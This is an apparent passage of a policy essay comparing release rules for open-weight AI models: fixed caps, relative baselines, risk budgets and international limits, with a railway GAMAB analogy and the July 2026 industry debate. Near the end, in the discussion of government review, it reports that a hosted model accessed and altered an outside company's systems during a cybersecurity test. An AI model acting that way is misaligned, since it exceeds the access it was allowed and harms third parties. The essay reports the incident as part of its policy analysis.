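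French law contains the same principle under the name GAME, "globally at least equivalent". According to STRMTG, the French government's technical service for ropeways and guided transport, a decree of May 2003 made it compulsory for urban systems such as metros and trams. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) explains that a 2017 decree kept this requirement. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) applies the principle to automated road transport. In some cases, an approved outside assessor must evaluate the method of proof, and state inspectors must formally approve it.

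Comparison is attractive in railway safety for the same reason as in AI. *Is it safe enough* (van Veen, 2017) calls drafting valid criteria for acceptable risk a "daunting task". With GAMAB, an engineer can ask whether a new line is as safe as the old ones instead of defending a particular number of deaths as acceptable.

Suppose a country has three approved metro systems, which cause 8, 10 and 12 deaths per billion journeys. An operator wants to open another. Its limit depends on which existing system sets the comparison:

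| Event | Safest system sets the limit | Operator may pick any approved system | Most dangerous system anywhere sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| A new approved metro achieves 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| An unapproved foreign metro opens with 30 | 6 | 12 | 30 |

If the safest system sets the limit on permitted risk, every safety improvement lowers it and nothing raises it. If the most dangerous system sets the limit, safety improvements have no effect and a single more dangerous newcomer raises it. A relative rule for open weights works the second way, because the baseline is the most dangerous model that anyone can download.

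The middle column matters because "any equivalent existing system" could mean every such system or just one. Even on the second, more lenient reading, the limit stays at 12. Each new metro must be at least as safe as one a regulator has already accepted, so no approval can make the next one easier to get. The limit would become stricter if the country closed its worst line. GAMAB therefore holds risk down both by using a safe system for comparison and by excluding systems that nobody has approved. By contrast, foreign open-weight models enter a developer's baseline without anyone's approval.

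The EU Code also uses this kind of comparison. A signatory can skip the usual outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The signatory cannot choose a reference model that it has good reason to think poses an unacceptable risk. A company can therefore use a dangerous foreign release to avoid the security duties in Commitment 6, but should not be able to use one to skip outside evaluation.

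Measurement errors tend to loosen a relative rule for open weights, but they tend to tighten a railway safety rule based on the best of several accident records. Serious accidents are rare, so the line with the cleanest record may have been lucky, and a regulator that uses that record as the standard will tend to be too strict.

The comparison with railways is limited because a dangerous metro abroad doesn't endanger passengers in Lyon, so it is no reason to allow a dangerous one there. But attackers can download a dangerous model released abroad and use it to harm people in Lyon, and withholding a similar French model would not remove that danger. GAMAB is therefore a better guide for harms that grow with use, such as accidents and bad advice, than for misuse by skilled attackers who already have a substitute.

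Making a train both faster and safer is also easier than making open weights both more capable and less dangerous. A model that finds software flaws for a defender will also find them for an attacker. If every new open-weight model had to be at least as safe as the safest one already published, developers might be able to publish only weak models, and the first careful release would limit all later ones.

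## Release rules that could hold a fixed risk level

A release rule could hold fixed either the danger of the models a particular developer publishes or the danger present in the world. In the small model, the danger in the world is L, the most dangerous capability available in open weights. A developer fully controls its own releases but only partly controls L. It can raise L by publishing a stronger model, but it cannot lower L or stop anyone else from raising it.

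A company that adopts a fixed cap alone can therefore keep its own models below a set level, but it can't keep L there. A relative rule without a cap keeps neither the company's models nor L below a set level, because the company's limit rises with L and its own releases can raise L further.

The earlier numbers (L = 40, d = 4, C = 60) show the difference. Suppose foreign developers publish models at 50, 60 and 70 regardless of what anyone else does. At the start and after each foreign release, one Western developer publishes the most dangerous model its rule permits.

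| Western developer's rule | Permitted at the start | After a foreign model at 50 | After one at 60 | After one at 70 | L at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Relative rule | 44 | 54 | 64 | 74 | 74 |
| Combined rule | 44 | 54 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Baseline frozen at the start | 44 | 44 | 44 | 44 | 70 |

By the end, the strictest and loosest rules differ by 30 points in what the developer may publish, but by only 4 points in L. As long as foreign developers keep to their own release schedule, a company's choice of rule mostly affects its own models.

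### A fixed cap

A cap works best if the company writes it down before it has a finished model to release. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting systems into categories of expected harm and deciding in advance how a company will respond to systems in each category. A cap on open release could be the boundary of one of these categories.

The company also has to set its publication limit somewhat below its cap. If its tests have a standard error of 3 points, a model whose true level is 60 will score below 55 about 5 per cent of the time. To catch 95 per cent of such models, the company should publish only up to a score of about 55. Better software and retraining can also make published weights more dangerous after release, which this limit does not account for. The EU Code of Practice calls for a safety margin that covers both test error and later progress, but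 *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that companies often omit such a margin.

A cap on capability does not fix the level of risk, because the same model does more harm when there are more attackers or weaker defences. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler and colleagues) therefore considers risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds. A risk threshold states directly how much harm, at what probability, is too much. But nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably, so the paper recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they decide.

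This is sensible, but it gives a company a way to loosen its cap without admitting it. Suppose the risk threshold is a 1 per cent yearly chance of a given disaster, and the company's analysts think a model at 60 would reach it. Under commercial pressure, they might decide that the right figure is 66. The company could then truthfully say that it had not changed the risk it accepts. Outsiders could catch this only if the company published its reasoning for how the cap follows from the risk threshold.

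The main drawback of a cap is losing the good that the withheld models would have done. A cap is weakest after a foreign developer has exceeded it.

### Adding a relative rule to the cap

The combined rule prevents the immediate jump to 60 that a fixed cap allows. In the table, L reaches 60 only when a foreign model does. If foreign models gain 10 points a year, the relative half of the rule gives defenders two extra years before they face that level of danger.

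Those two years are also a drawback, because the developer has to hold back models that it considers safe enough by its own cap, and its customers may use foreign ones instead. The relative half also brings all the difficulties of measuring L, though the cap limits the damage a mistake can do.

The rule must keep a model unpublished if it fails either test. If passing the relative test can excuse exceeding the cap, the company in effect has only a relative rule. OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss did not settle whether failing one test would block release, because the model passed both.

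### A baseline frozen at a past date

A developer can also measure every model against the technology of one fixed year. This catches the gradual growth that a moving baseline hides.

Mathematically, this is a fixed cap in another form. A baseline frozen at 40 with an allowed increase of 20 permits the same models as a cap of 60. The practical difference is that the developer runs a comparison instead of defending an absolute number. The comparison becomes harder every year, because an uplift study needs a control group that works without newer AI. Such people will be difficult to find and increasingly unlike real attackers. (Old open weights help a little here, since researchers can still download the models of 2023 and rebuild part of the baseline.)

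The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the choice between static and moving standards as an open problem. A static standard could put a careful developer at a disadvantage, and the developer may be unable to sustain it without industry-wide or international standards. A moving standard invites "risk creep". Both problems appear in the table, where the developer with the frozen baseline ends up 26 points behind the best foreign model, while the developer with the relative rule ends up 4 points ahead of that model and 30 points above its own starting limit.

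The Forum suggests that developers promise safety standards as strict as the current ecosystem baseline and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. This could stop companies that host their models from undercutting one another. It would achieve much less for open weights, because once a foreign developer has published a strong model whose safeguards anyone can remove, matching the baseline requires almost nothing.

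### A shared budget

Safety limits usually apply to each machine or each hour of use. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, according to figures from Koessler and colleagues cited in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. If airlines fly twice as many hours, the expected number of such failures doubles, even though they still comply with the limit. A limit on the added risk from each open-weight release would likewise let total risk rise with the number of releases.

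A risk budget closes this gap by limiting the total risk. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes such a budget for the components of a single AI system, and governments could apply the idea to a group of developers. In the earlier example, the yearly chance of a large cyberattack was 3 per cent, and one new model added 0.2 percentage points. If governments set a ceiling of 4 per cent, developers could make five such releases. If better network security reduced the chance by 0.4 percentage points, they could make two more.

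The GAMAB principle for railways already allows a reduction in one risk to offset an increase in another. For AI, it would be safer to keep a separate risk budget for each danger. Otherwise, a developer could offset a greater risk of a pandemic by reducing online fraud.

A common budget would encourage developers to publish quickly, before their rivals use up the allowance. Governments could prevent that by dividing it in advance or auctioning it. They would have more trouble with developers outside the scheme. Suppose a foreign release adds 1.5 points. If it counts towards the budget, the total risk is already 4.5 per cent and the members have to stop, although they have published nothing. If it doesn't count, the members can still add their full point and the total reaches 5.5 per cent. The scheme can therefore limit only the risk its members add.

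The allowance could also renew every year, which would limit the rate of increase, as *marginal risk is bs* calls for. At 4 points a year, L would take five years to rise from 40 to 60. It would then keep rising, because a yearly allowance limits only how fast it rises.

### A threshold that moves with defences

A fixed numerical threshold can become too strict as society gets better at stopping attacks, so Tse and colleagues let their thresholds depend on the state of society's defences.

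Suppose measured defences improve by 3 points a year. After three years the cap has risen from 60 to 69, while foreign models have gone from 40 to 70. Subtracting the 9-point improvement in defences from 70 puts L at 61. The developer's own releases still carry no more net danger than the original cap of 60 allowed, but the danger in the world is now slightly above it because foreign models improved faster than the defences.

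The difficulty is measurement. Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgement over several factors, not a separate test for each. That is reasonable for a developer deciding about one model, but it is too loose for a rule meant to hold risk at a fixed level, because a company that wants to publish can always point to some improvement. A stricter version would use figures that outsiders can check, such as the share of DNA synthesis orders that suppliers screen, or the number of days between a security fix and its installation on most computers. It would also count only improvements that have already happened, so that a company could not justify a release by the defences it expects the release to make possible.

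The threshold must also be able to fall if a new kind of attack defeats existing defences, but models already published under the higher threshold will remain available. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that if a published model turns out to belong in their red zone, the only remaining response is to strengthen defences elsewhere. This is a reason to raise the threshold more slowly than the measurements would allow.

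### Staged or restricted access

A developer with a model above its cap has options between publishing it and withholding it. Tse and colleagues list several, including access for vetted researchers, downloads for approved users, and hosting the model while the developer evaluates an open release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) likewise proposes that the degree of openness depend on demonstrated safety. Developers would open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed, and the burden of proof would be on them.

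Hosted access does not change L, provided nobody steals or copies the model. Downloads for approved users are riskier. If 200 organisations each have an independent 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 63 per cent. Restricted access also loses some of the benefits of openness; for example, a small company in a poor country is less likely to pass vetting than a large American bank.

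If the last stage is always publication, staging only delays the danger, but the delay can be useful. In the earlier example, a Western model 4 points ahead lost its lead in about five months. If foreign progress continues as expected, a developer that restricts access for that long before publishing will not raise L.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers begin with closed or structured access and publish weights, the last stage, only after a sufficient period in which no substantial risks or harms have emerged. But filters and account bans are in place during this period, and publication will remove them. A year without incidents on a hosted service is therefore good evidence about accidents in ordinary use but weak evidence about what attackers will do with the weights. The developer would still have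 to retrain the model for harmful tasks and test the result.

### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, reports suggested that some American officials were considering a ban on US companies using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies that signed it. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined within days, although both offer mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not sign.

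The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a prohibition. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models, and that open models let many teams find and repair weaknesses. Closed models can also be breached or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories want governments to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

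That last request is hard to combine with a fixed cap. A cap has to apply before the harm, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards. If models at 60 are the first to cause a clear disaster, L will already be at least 60 when governments respond. The signatories could answer that weaker models would do some damage first and give warning. This is plausible for cyberattacks, which vary widely in size, but less so for an engineered pandemic, where the first demonstrated harm might be enormous.

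Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter three days after its date, in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes him as trying to oppose bans while supporting tougher controls on the most powerful systems.

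Amodei wants those systems, open or closed and from any country, to undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models would be exempt. He also disputes that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. If he is right, a threshold tied to defences would hardly move in biology, even if it rose quickly in cyber.

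Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would face less competition if open ones disappeared, though Amodei says that has never been his goal. Several signatories sell the chips or rent out the computers that run open models.

Mandatory testing becomes a release rule only once someone decides which results should stop a release. If a regulator blocks every model that scores above 60, the limit is fixed. If it blocks only models that add a lot to what people can already download, the limit is relative, and each foreign release raises it. Amodei's reply does not specify which results should stop a release.

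Government review has the same gap. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) criticises the Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews because they apparently exclude open weights. His example is Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1, which accessed and altered an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta planned to publish the weights of a later version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should exempt it from the same checks.

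A common objection is that reviewing an open model is pointless when anyone can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. A better answer may be that reviewers should test the model with its safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so that the review measures what attackers will have.

MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail. He accepts that determined criminals abroad could still get them, but points out that most people download weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, which American law can reach. Such a ban would make the most dangerous models harder to find and run, which would hinder novices more than professional hackers. It would not lower L.

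### A limit agreed between countries

A cap holds L at 60 only if every developer able to exceed it complies. Amodei says that testing, too, would have to be global to be effective, and that this would need the Chinese government's agreement. He thinks agreement may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI. MacCarthy proposes making compliance with US safety rules a condition of access to the American market for all models. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Their statement was more about automated AI research than open weights, but it reflects the same belief that companies cannot safely slow down individually.

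Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, thinks that an agreement to limit frontier open-weight models would be less likely if the United States alone held back. If only China had such models, an American proposal to limit them would look like an attempt to cripple China's industry, whereas if both countries had them, each would give up something comparable. He also hopes that American researchers will find safeguards that are hard to remove and share them with China, much as the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

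This strategy conflicts with a unilateral cap. With the best Chinese model at 70, American companies would have to publish at about 70 to gain the standing that Hedlin describes, so they would have to abandon a cap of 60 before they could negotiate one. But Hedlin also wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set criteria for performance and safety. If the safety criteria included a cap, the money would offset part of the handicap that worries the Frontier Model Forum.

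Compliance would be unusually easy to check, at least for open weights, because any government can download and test a published model, whereas inspectors may never learn of a secret training run. The remaining loophole is a "leak" that a developer arranges or does little to prevent. Companies in countries outside the agreement would also have more to gain from exceeding the cap, because the leading developers would have left them the market for open models above it.

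An agreement can stop L from rising but cannot reduce it, so if L is 70 when the countries sign, 70 is the lowest level they can hold. If L rises 10 points a year, each year of negotiation adds 10 points to that minimum.

### After a foreign model has passed the cap

Suppose the best foreign open-weight model stands at 70, and a Western company with a cap of 60 has finished a model at 68.

Supporters of publishing can point out that L is 70 whether or not the company releases its model, since skilled attackers already have the better one. If the company keeps its promise, it denies the new model to hospitals, researchers and security teams, and leaves them to use a foreign model whose developer may have been less careful. Hedlin expects that Chinese models would spread further if Americans withdrew.

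Supporters of the cap can answer that L measures only the best capability available. A second model can still do harm if it is cheaper to run, reaches novices or attracts millions of users. The foreign model may also have passed 60 only in cyber. If it is at 45 in biology, a cap of 60 in biology is as useful as before. Replacing the cap with a relative rule would let the company publish at 74, which would exceed the foreign model and raise L. A company that still observes its cap can also join an international limit without changing its policy.

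A compromise would let the company release models above 60, but only if they are clearly less dangerous in every area than a model already available at a similar running cost. "Clearly" has to include a margin for error. If the highest foreign score is about 3 points too high, as in the earlier example of four equal models, the company should stop at a measured 67 or lower and would have to delay the model at 68.

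The compromise would keep the company from raising L. But the company's own limit would rise from 60 to 67, and to 77 once a foreign model reached 80, so the limit would no longer hold the danger of its releases fixed. This matters little if the cap was meant to limit what skilled attackers can get, because they already have something better. But if the company set the cap to limit the harm it is willing to contribute to, the foreign release is not a reason to change it.
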